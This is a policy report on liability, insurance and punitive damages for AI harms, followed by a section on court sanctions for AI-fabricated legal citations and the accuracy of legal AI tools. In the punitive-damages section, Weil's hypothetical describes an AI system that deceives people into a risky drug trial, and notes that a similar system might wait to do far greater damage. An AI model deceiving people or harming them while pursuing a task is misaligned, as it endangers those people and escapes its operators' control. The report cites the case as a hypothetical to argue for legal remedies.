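China offers more direct evidence because it introduced environmental liability insurance in stages. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *New evidence of moral hazard*, used the staged introduction to compare changes in companies' behaviour as the policies took effect. They found that the policies led firms to put significantly less effort into treating water pollution. The effect was weaker where the authorities supervised firms strictly and among firms with strong environmental awareness. Chen and colleagues note that most earlier studies, mainly of American firms, had found the opposite.

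A theoretical model shows how this can happen even if an insurer charges more for pollution. Iannucci and Tampieri (2025), in *Environmental Responsibility as a Strategic Driver for Insurance Decisions*, imagine a firm in which one department buys insurance and another decides how much pollution to remove. For an ordinary profit-seeking firm, the second department chooses

z = t + (1 − b)A

where z is the amount of pollution removed, t is the tax on each unit of pollution, b is the share of accident losses that the insurer pays, and A is the expected accident loss from each unit, adjusted for the firm's dislike of risk. If t is 2 and A is 6, the department removes 8 units without insurance, 5 with half the loss insured and 2 with all of it insured. In the model the premium does rise with pollution, but it comes out of the other department's budget. A company could make the same mistake with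 AI if its legal department paid the premium while its product team decided how much to spend on accuracy.

Iannucci and Tampieri cite several papers as evidence that insurance is related to environmental performance, including one by Chen and colleagues and one by Shi and colleagues (2023) on insurance and pollution emissions in China. The papers' findings differ. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Pollution Liability Insurance of Health Risk and Corporate Environmental Performance*, studied publicly traded companies in heavily polluting industries and found that insurance improved their environmental performance. However, they identified the insured companies from a published list, and those companies may already have differed from the others in ways that affected their pollution.

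The best evidence against the critics comes from Shenzhen, which required electroplating and circuit-board manufacturers to buy pollution insurance. In *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China* (2024), Cassidy, Wu and Zhang compared these manufacturers with firms that did not face the requirement, in other industries and in a neighbouring city. They found that the requirement reduced environmental violations by 0.48 a year per firm, or 72%.

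Only about half the firms obeyed the rule and bought insurance, yet the uninsured firms also committed fewer violations. In the version published in 2026, the researchers attribute this to firms expecting to have to buy insurance eventually and knowing that a poor record would make it more expensive. They also found signs of moral hazard: in the 2024 version, insured firms committed about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones. That difference is much smaller than the overall improvement, so on these figures the incentive from premiums easily outweighed the carelessness that insurance encouraged.

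The uninsured firms may instead have improved because officials cracked down on electroplating and circuit-board factories in Shenzhen at the same time. A crackdown would have given both insured and uninsured firms a reason to behave better, and comparisons with other industries and another city would not have removed its effect. Even if premiums were responsible, the result depended on insurers being able to look up a factory's official violations, and AI insurers mostly lack a comparable public record of AI companies' errors.

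### Rules imposed before harm occurs

Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to set rules for AI companies in advance instead of waiting for lawsuits and premiums to change their behaviour. They would start by requiring companies to report harms and to audit and test their systems.

California took a step in this direction in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed S.B. 53, which requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they have put in place. In 2024 he had vetoed a bill that would have made some AI companies liable for harm caused by their models. S.B. 53 limits penalties to $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Schwarcz and Wolff nevertheless welcome the law, because they think the information will help governments and insurers learn which safeguards work.

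Their alternative also has problems, and they admit that regulators will get some things wrong. A regulator that doesn't know how to make an AI system safe can't choose the right safeguards any better than an insurer can. If it requires the wrong test, companies may spend money on passing it without reducing their error rates. The regulator may also be slow to correct the mistake, which was one reason officials put their hopes in insurers in 2012. Reporting rules are easier to write, but they only capture failures that somebody notices and attributes to AI.

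Reporting and liability can also work together. California's 2002 reporting law led to lawsuits because people found out what had happened to their data. Trout also supports disclosure rules, arguing that those for cybersecurity made it harder for companies to hide damaging incidents and so encouraged them and their insurers to focus on preventing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff think that earlier reporting would have produced a stronger cyber insurance industry, because insurers would have known more about which security measures worked.

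## The view that catastrophic risk needs its own liability rules

A company cannot pay damages that exceed everything it owns, even with better reporting. Suppose an AI developer could pay at most $100 billion, and a precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth $5 billion to society, which is half a percent of $1 trillion. It is worth only $0.5 billion to the developer, because the developer would lose $100 billion and other people would bear the rest. If the precaution costs $2 billion, the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

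Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay the full damages it could owe, which leaves it indifferent to any harm beyond what it can pay. The developer gains nothing from making a disaster smaller unless the loss falls below $100 billion. For example, a safeguard that reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $200 billion would save it no money.

Strict liability doesn't solve this problem on its own, and it can give a weaker incentive than negligence. A developer that is liable regardless of fault expects to pay $1 billion without the precaution and $0.5 billion with it, so it will spend at most $0.5 billion on the precaution. Under negligence, taking the precaution could end its liability and save the full $1 billion. Both amounts are far below $5 billion. Negligence also gives this stronger incentive only if a court would have found the developer at fault for omitting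 the precaution, and experts agree on few precautions that make an advanced AI system safe.

### Damages for disasters that nearly happened

Law professor Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Weil proposes two changes that would make developers pay for that risk before a disaster happens.

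The first is to treat the training and release of advanced AI models as an abnormally dangerous activity. Courts already apply strict liability to activities that are uncommon and can cause great harm even when people are careful. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries that result, whatever precautions they took. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil contrasts this with negligence. After a road accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. In a negligence case against an AI developer, a court would probably examine how the developer tested the system, but not the decision to release a system that nobody fully understood.

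In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil imagines a developer that thinks its new model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. He wants the developer to have a reason to wait six months for better tools to examine the model. Strict liability would provide that reason by putting a price on the decision to release the model sooner.

The second change addresses the judgment-proof problem. Courts would award punitive damages, on top of the victim's compensation, when a system causes a modest harm in a way that suggests it could have caused an enormous one. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. They can sue, and the companies responsible can afford to pay them. But the deception shows that those companies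 used a system they did not control, and another system with the same fault might have waited for a chance to do far more damage.

Weil gives a formula for the award in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N is the expected cost of the disasters that nobody could compensate, judged by what the developer should have known when it trained or released the system. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of disaster. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries.

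A system might have a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, which makes N $10 million. If it also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring one person, who would receive $1 million in compensation, CT is $1,000 and CP is $1 million, or 1,000 times as large. If EP equals EA, the punitive award is $10 million multiplied by 1,000, or $10 billion. Before release, the developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of owing that award, so its expected punitive payment is $10 million, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe.

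However, Weil is inconsistent about CT, first defining it as expected harm and then suggesting estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. In this example that would be $1 million, so the award would fall to $10 million and the developer's expected payment to $10,000. Only the original definition makes developers expect to pay for roughly as much harm as they expect to cause, which is Weil's aim. The two versions give similar answers when a system injures people regularly enough that the actual harm is close to the expected harm.

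The proposal also depends on near misses being much more common than disasters. The table keeps N at $10 million and assumes the developer can pay at most $100 billion.

| Chance of a near miss that reaches court | Near misses per disaster | Award needed | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $100 billion | $10 million |
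| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $1 trillion | $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | $10 trillion | $100,000 |

In the last two rows the developer is judgment-proof again, this time because it can't pay the full punitive award. Weil accepts this limit and, if near misses turn out to be rare, would consider requiring developers to get a regulator's approval before release, as drug companies must.

A developer might also try to prevent the near misses without making a disaster less likely. In the first row, the developer gains little from this, because halving the chance of a near miss doubles the award. In the third row, halving that chance halves the expected payment, because the developer already can't pay in full. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that developers could have strong incentives to prevent only the near misses, and proposes giving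 EP heavy weight so that the largest awards go to injuries that developers can prevent only by also reducing the larger risk.

That requires a jury to measure the connection and estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil suggests that specialists test whether a model could cause each kind of disaster and how likely it would be to do so. Adding up the results would give a minimum for N, since the specialists might overlook some dangers. Both sides would call experts, who disagree deeply about these risks. Weil thinks juries' mistakes matter little if their awards are right on average, but this is true only if developers can pay the awards in full. If the correct award is $100 billion and juries are equally likely to choose $50 billion or $150 billion, a developer with $100 billion will pay $75 billion on average.

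American law doesn't currently allow such awards. Courts require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Constitution limits how far those damages can exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards significantly above a single-digit ratio would be valid, and the ratio in the example is 10,000 to 1. A legislature could drop the recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit, so Weil would also need judges to count the avoided disaster as part of the harm.

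### Harms and benefits that lawsuits miss

Some damage is too hard to trace to a developer. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its work, which helps slower competitors catch up. The leading developers then rush out their own models, and one of those models causes an accident. The publication made the accident more likely, but the accident's victims couldn't realistically sue the developer that published. Weil sees the same difficulty with AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere in elections. Developers might also move to countries with weaker liability rules, where foreign victims would struggle to collect. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments.

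Critics also worry that heavy liability would keep useful products off the market. Weil replies that if a product's benefits exceed its risks, its developer and customers should be willing to pay for both. This assumes that they receive nearly all the benefits. Suppose customers would pay $4 billion for a medical research model, its discoveries would be worth another $3 billion to other people, and its expected harm is $5 billion. Society would gain $2 billion from the model, but full liability would stop its release. Governments could subsidise such a product, but they would first have to identify it.

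Scholars also disagree about whether liability should give way to regulation. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan and two co-authors described tort law as a gap-filler until governments adopt proper rules for advanced AI. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the problem that people other than the developer bear the risk, and that it doesn't require officials to know how to make a model safe. Weil isn't against regulation, but wants each new law to include a savings clause, which preserves people's existing right to sue. Without one, a judge might decide that a developer that followed the rules owes its victims nothing.

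### The nuclear model

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes capping developers' liability and requiring them to insure up to the cap. The proposal is modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants. The Act requires a plant's operator to carry liability insurance. If the damage from an accident exceeds that policy, the operators of all the large reactors in the country must contribute to a second fund. The Act caps the industry's total liability at the combined amount of the policy and the fund. The operator's cover also protects the companies that designed and supplied the plant, so victims don't have to work out which company was to blame. After a serious release of radiation, the operator gives up most of the defences it could use in an ordinary lawsuit.

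Trout would apply similar rules to what the paper calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable, and their liability would be exclusive, so victims could claim only from them. Courts wouldn't have to divide the blame among the developer, the deployer and their suppliers, but victims would still have to show that the AI system caused their loss. Insurers would benefit too, since one accident could no longer lead to claims under several companies' policies. However, a deployer that switched off a safeguard would owe nothing to the people it hurt. Trout expects deployers to have less influence over safety as AI systems become more autonomous.

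Trout and Weil disagree mainly about the cap. Trout argues that unlimited liability would make premiums prohibitive and discourage innovation that benefits other people. By this argument, a cap far above $200 billion would probably make developers use AI less without making them more careful, but Trout gives no measurements to support this. In the opening example, a $200 billion policy with an accurate premium would make the precaution worth $1 billion to the developer, twice its value without the policy. A developer would still turn down a $3 billion precaution that was worth $5 billion to society. Weil thinks that a cap like Price-Anderson's makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than to prevent disasters.

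Trout's case for compulsory insurance rests partly on how nuclear insurers behave. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, is the only provider of liability cover for nuclear accidents. There have been too few accidents to calculate premiums from past claims, so the pool studies how an accident could develop, sends specialist engineers to inspect plants, and gives the operators its reports and recommendations. Plants must carry the insurance and can't buy it elsewhere, so the pool needn't worry that competitors will copy its work or lure away customers who dislike inspections.

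Nuclear operators also police one another. Many belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one company ignored repeated warnings, INPO showed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

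It is hard to know how much the insurers themselves improved safety, because government inspectors were examining the same plants and every American plant was insured, which leaves no uninsured group for comparison. The industry founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, 22 years after the Price-Anderson Act. Trout also credits peer pressure, the industry's dependence on public trust and the constant threat of tougher regulation. Weil adds that capped liability combined with strict regulation almost entirely stifled the growth of nuclear power. If regulation was the main cause, capping liability alone would not keep useful AI products from being stifled too.

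### A narrow mandate and an insurer owned by its customers

In a longer 2025 article, Trout argued that for AI developers too, insurance can add least for ordinary product accidents and most for catastrophes that harm outsiders. Developers may neglect such catastrophes partly because they couldn't pay the full damages, but there are other reasons. They are racing for market share, and much of the benefit of their safety research goes to competitors. A disaster at one developer would damage every developer's reputation. The companies that most underestimate the danger may also move fastest and come to dominate the industry. Insurance replaces the founders' estimate of the risk with the insurer's, which sets the premium.

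Trout doesn't expect the right kind of insurance to appear without legislation, but warns against a broad mandate. Requiring developers to buy $1 billion of cover for every sort of AI error would do little about catastrophic risk. A developer with $100 billion could already pay a $1 billion claim, so the policy would weaken its incentive to prevent small losses without adding any incentive to prevent the largest ones. Trout prefers a mandate that covers only the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies usually exclude. This mandate would forbid developers to use a pure captive, an insurer owned by the one company it covers, because that would leave the risk with the developer's owners and bring in no outsider to assess it.

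Trout thinks the ideal provider is a single specialist insurer for the few largest developers, preferably a mutual. Trout, Kvist and Dattani developed this idea in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026). Their mutual would enforce safety standards, have its members review one another's incidents and pool their safety research. They argue that courts are too slow to manage the risks of advanced AI, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Pooled research would also fill a gap in liability that Weil acknowledges, which is that even a developer that pays for all the harm it causes will spend too little on research its competitors can use for free.

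Developers would have a stronger reason to join a mutual if they were liable for one another's disasters. The legal scholar Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed this in Lawfare and called it shared residual liability. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible developer could pay, the other leading developers would owe the rest. With ten developers worth $100 billion each, the precaution in the opening example would still be worth only $0.5 billion to the developer that needed it, but it would also be worth $0.5 billion to each of the other nine, or $4.5 billion to them combined. They would have good reason to pay for the $2 billion precaution or press their competitor to buy it. According to a summary by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), many of the largest American law firms have formed mutuals even though they compete for clients.

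Trout also says mutuals have a less disputed safety record than commercial insurers, citing Abraham and Schwarcz, who are generally sceptical of regulation by insurance. But a mutual of AI developers would face problems that a mutual of law firms doesn't. Its members would have to let competitors examine their most valuable secrets. Each would prefer the others to pay for a precaution that protected them all. They might also set standards that kept new companies out of the market, or be lenient with one another because strict rules would slow them all down. And a mutual's money comes mainly from its members, so a disaster that destroyed confidence in the whole industry would reduce their ability to pay just when victims needed the money.

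### A federal backstop

Some losses are so large that only a government could pay for them. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop, like Price-Anderson's, for catastrophic AI losses that private insurers can't absorb, such as those from a single model failure that hits thousands of businesses at once. Its paper also cites the federal terrorism insurance programme, under which the government shares insurers' losses after a major attack. The backstop would come in stages, and pricing it would require loss figures from a national database of AI incidents, which the paper also recommends.

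A backstop would help victims, but its effect on safety depends on where the government's share begins. If taxpayers cover only losses above the $100 billion that a developer can pay, the developer's incentive stays the same, because it would never have paid for those losses. If they cover everything above $20 billion, the precaution in the opening example is worth only $0.1 billion to the developer, a fifth of its value under ordinary liability. The government could correct this by charging developers a fee that rose with their risk, but it would have to measure that risk as accurately as any insurer. CSIS's main aim is to keep businesses adopting AI, which a cheap backstop would achieve even if it made developers less careful.

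Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks why taxpayers should support private AI companies. Governments have helped pay for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents, but Tran thinks it is less clear that AI provides a comparable public benefit. An American backstop also would not settle who compensates people in other countries. Tran points out that courts may disagree about which country's law applies, and many countries have weak insurance markets.

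### The Illinois proposal to shield developers

OpenAI backed a bill in Illinois that would have reduced developers' liability for catastrophes. Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), in February 2026. It covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing power or exceed a set amount of computation in training. It defines critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

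A developer would not be liable for critical harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its risk assessments. The protocol would summarise how the developer tested for danger, what it would do if it found any and how it protected the model from theft. The developer could redact trade secrets. It could also qualify for this protection by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. The protection would end if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

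An OpenAI spokesperson said this approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). A conditional shield can be a sound bargain in principle. In the opening example, a developer without the precaution expects to pay $1 billion in damages. If the state offered to remove that liability in exchange for the precaution, the developer would spend up to $1 billion to qualify, compared with $0.5 billion under strict liability. The public would give up damages that it mostly could not have collected. A developer would also know in advance what it had to do, which might encourage it to release useful products it would otherwise hold back.

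But SB 3444 let developers write most of the conditions for its liability shield themselves, and it set no minimum level of safety for their protocols. A developer could leave a precaution out of its protocol and still qualify, so taking the precaution would not reduce its liability unless leaving it out was reckless. The bill would also have reduced liability as the harm grew. A developer whose carelessness led to a weapon that injured 99 people could face a negligence claim, but the shield would apply if the weapon injured 100.

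Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but academics without that interest made similar objections. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, so the bill set a very low standard by protecting developers unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible". Weil had also criticised Anthropic's position on an earlier Californian bill, which was that developers should be liable after a catastrophe had occurred if their safety protocols fell short of best practice. Weil considered this useless against disasters too large for any company to pay for.

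SB 3444 never reached a vote of the full Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires outside audits of the safety of AI models. Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026) reports that the governor signed it in July and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. An amendment made clear that the law creates no civil liability, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. This gives developers much less protection than SB 3444 would have, because the law creates no new claims but does not block existing ones.

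Other states have considered shields with stricter conditions. A California bill, SB 813, would have protected developers that met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. It failed, but AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut has approved a trial in which certification will help companies in court without fully protecting them. By contrast, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat in Congress proposed a draft bill in October 2026 that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

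## Have sanctions for fabricated citations made legal AI more accurate?

Judges began punishing lawyers for citing cases invented by AI without waiting for new liability laws. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. Their brief cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that the French researcher Damien Charlotin maintains. The lawyers first stood by the decisions and filed supposed copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. They said they had used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases.

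The programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to deter other lawyers. Willison (2025) called this naive after the database reached 116 cases in May 2025, 20 of them from that month.

### A steep rise and a possible fall

Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 cases in a database at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the database had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. Vaquill, which sells legal data, downloaded the entries and found that American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026.

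Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports a later total of 2,334 cases and the first sign of a decline. Charlotin found 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools.

Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, so 944 of the 2,334 cases date from earlier years. The database held only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin found about a quarter of the older cases after that date. The pace of new entries has also slowed, from about five a day between mid-May and mid-October to three or four a day since. That points to a real decline, although the pace also depends on how hard one person looks. In December 2025 Charlotin told Bloomberg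 Law that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much".

Legal publishers' records suggest that Charlotin's database has the scale about right. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), it listed 1,058 American cases in early June 2026. By then, the research services Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings about fabricated citations on 889 and 797 decisions respectively. In the United Kingdom, the barrister Matthew Lee's separate tracker of suspected and confirmed cases shows no fall yet. It listed 76 cases in early September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

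### Why the count is not an error rate

Charlotin's database mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on false material from an AI system. Some of these cases ended with only a warning. The database can't include fabrications that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain no errors.

Lawyers have also been using AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Suppose lawyers filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents one year and 300,000 the next, and courts caught fabrications in 200 of the first group and 400 of the second. The number of documents caught would double, but the share caught would fall by a third.

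Sanctions can themselves increase the number of reported fabrications. Bloomberg Law reports that opposing lawyers have learned to ask for payment for the time they spend on a brief with fabricated citations. These lawyers now have a financial reason to look for fabrications, so courts may hear about errors that would once have gone unnoticed.

If sanctions deter people, lawyers should have improved more than people who represent themselves, because courts usually punish lawyers more heavily. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York state judges were not imposing large fines on non-lawyers. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that people without lawyers have accounted for a larger share of fabricated-citation cases every year. That could be because lawyers are becoming more careful or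 because non-lawyers are taking up AI faster. The number of cases involving lawyers was still rising in 2026, so at best sanctions have slowed its growth.

The errors are changing as well. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, notes that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, now often sees false quotations and false statements of law instead of wholly invented cases. These are harder to spot, so a fall in the count could be partly because courts are missing more errors.

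### Fines, fees and new court rules

Most penalties are small. Vaquill found a payment in only 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, and a professional sanction in 116. The median payment was $3,000. Both Vaquill and UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* report some far larger penalties.

| Case | Payment | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | $5,000 | Letters to the client and to judges named in the fake decisions |
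| *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) | $15,000 from each of two lawyers, plus more than $30,000 in fees and double costs | Referral for possible discipline |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | About $110,000 | Permanent dismissal of the clients' claims |
| *Rivera v. Triad Properties* (2026) | More than $47,000 in fees | Three-month suspension from one federal court, and removal from the case |
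| *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort* (2026) | More than $55,000 in fees | Referral to the state bar, which licenses lawyers |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | $2,500 from each lawyer | Six-month suspension from one appeals court |

The largest sanctions consist mostly of the other side's legal fees. In the Oregon case, only $15,500 was a fine. A fee award depends on how long the opposing lawyers spent dealing with the false material, so a lawyer who withdraws it early can expect to pay less.

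Judges also reduce penalties when lawyers are honest about their mistakes. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit complained that news stories, training and judges' appeals had not stopped the problem from growing. It fined the lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more open. This gives lawyers a good reason to admit a fabrication once somebody finds it, but it also lowers the penalty for the original mistake.

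Some lawyers have reoffended even after a warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who cited fake cases again after promising a court not to. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Bloomberg Law that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention.

Courts have started to add a duty to check citations to their rules. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) counts more than 100 orders from American judges on AI in court filings. Some require disclosure of its use, and others ban it. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes similar proposals in Texas and from the State Bar of California. The Fifth Circuit considered its own rule but decided against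 it.

These rules require lawyers to check their work. None sets a maximum error rate for the AI system, so a lawyer can comply while using a tool that often invents cases.

### Who bears the cost

Judges impose these penalties on the people who file the documents. The tool's maker pays nothing, and any claim against it would need a separate lawsuit. The maker may not lose customers either, because courts often don't establish which tool was responsible. Vaquill found that the database described the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American lawyer cases. Among the entries that named a tool, about 57 mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold specifically to lawyers.

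People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American cases, or 59%. Many can't afford a lawyer or a professional research service, and Liu and colleagues note that some providers charge up to $100 for a single search. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that lawyers and self-represented litigants caught with AI errors had most often used chatbots. A fine may persuade someone to stop using a free chatbot, but is unlikely to make them pay for a better one.

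Fabricated citations also harm people other than the lawyers who file them. Clients can lose their cases, as they did in Oregon. Judges and their clerks have to search for decisions that don't exist, and fee awards don't compensate them for that time. A Texas judge sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the other side had supplied. Opposing lawyers can recover their fees, but not always easily. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer gave the lawyers who uncovered his errors the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

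### What lawyers will pay for

Vendors clearly believe that lawyers will pay for reliability. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, advertises its CoCounsel assistant as "Fiduciary-Grade AI". Earlier LexisNexis advertising, quoted in *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, went further and promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Such advertising is evidence that lawyers worry about false citations, but weak evidence that sanctions caused the worry. A lawyer who relies on a case that doesn't exist can lose the argument and the client even if the judge imposes no fine.

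A vendor's promise to reimburse lawyers for sanctions would be stronger evidence, because it would give the vendor a direct reason to prevent fabrications. Law firms could ask for this promise when negotiating contracts, but the vendor would probably exclude cases in which nobody had checked the output, and those cases most often lead to sanctions.

An expensive tool doesn't protect the lawyer who uses it. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* points out that the lawyer had apparently used the tool after August 2025, so it was not an early version. The court, as quoted by Vaquill, warned that the risk remains even when lawyers buy from "trusted legal technology providers".

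Law firms have reason to spend money on policies and training instead. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee filed quotations that didn't exist. The court made the lawyer pay $2,500 personally and spared the firm. A malpractice insurer, which covers a law firm's professional mistakes, could follow the same logic, since asking whether staff check every citation would be easier than measuring the accuracy of every tool they use.

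Some lawyers also buy programs that check citations. Charlotin sells one called PelAIkan, which checks three documents a month for free and charges for more, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). It competes with free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project. Anyone can look up a citation in the project's CourtListener database, and developers can use its software to check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations.

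### How accurate legal AI has become

The best-known test of specialist legal tools, *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), dates from 2024 and covered products that search a database of real legal sources before they answer. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. Their hallucination rates were 17% and 33% respectively (LawNext, 2024), counting false statements about the law as well as fabricated citations. Both did better than GPT-4, the general-purpose model in the same test. Vendors have since replaced or updated these products.

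Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested newer products in July 2025 on 200 questions about American law. The three specialist tools answered accurately 78–81% of the time, and ChatGPT with web search did so 80% of the time. The specialist tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products got 74–78% and lawyers working without AI got 69%.

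In this test, the tools sold to lawyers weren't clearly more accurate than ChatGPT, which suggests that sanctions haven't created a strong market for accuracy. The tools did provide better sources, which help a lawyer who has to check the answer. The test may not represent the whole market, because vendors could withdraw before publication and the market leaders were missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The questions and products also differed from those of 2024, so the higher scores don't show how much any one tool improved.

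Liu and colleagues measured fabricated citations directly, and over a longer period. They gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models used in the free version of ChatGPT between late 2023 and late 2025. They looked up more than 8,000 citations and counted one as fabricated if the case did not exist or the name and reference belonged to different cases. The fabrication rate fell from around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

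The timing makes it unlikely that sanctions drove the improvement. The rate fell most before the end of 2024, and Charlotin's database lists only 18 American cases involving lawyers for 2023 and 2024 combined. The rate rose again in 2025, just as courts were punishing many more people. People drafting court documents are also a small part of ChatGPT's market, so OpenAI had little reason to design its free model around them. But the experiment ended with a model from late 2025, so it doesn't test Charlotin's explanation that better models reduced the number of cases in 2026.

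Newer tests check for subtler mistakes. Hicks describes research by Harvey, a legal AI company, which found that even the strongest models sometimes concede points they could have argued, drop strong arguments or rely on decisions that another court has set aside. A brief with serious errors like these may cite only real cases, so it might never appear in Charlotin's database.

### Checking citations instead of improving the model

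Even a low rate of fabrication is too high for a lawyer who files a brief without checking its citations. If each citation carried the same independent risk, a brief with 20 citations would have a 74% chance of containing at least one fabrication at GPT-5.1's rate. At the lowest rate Liu and colleagues measured, the chance would still be 22%. To bring the chance below 1%, a model would have to fabricate no more than about one citation in 2,000.

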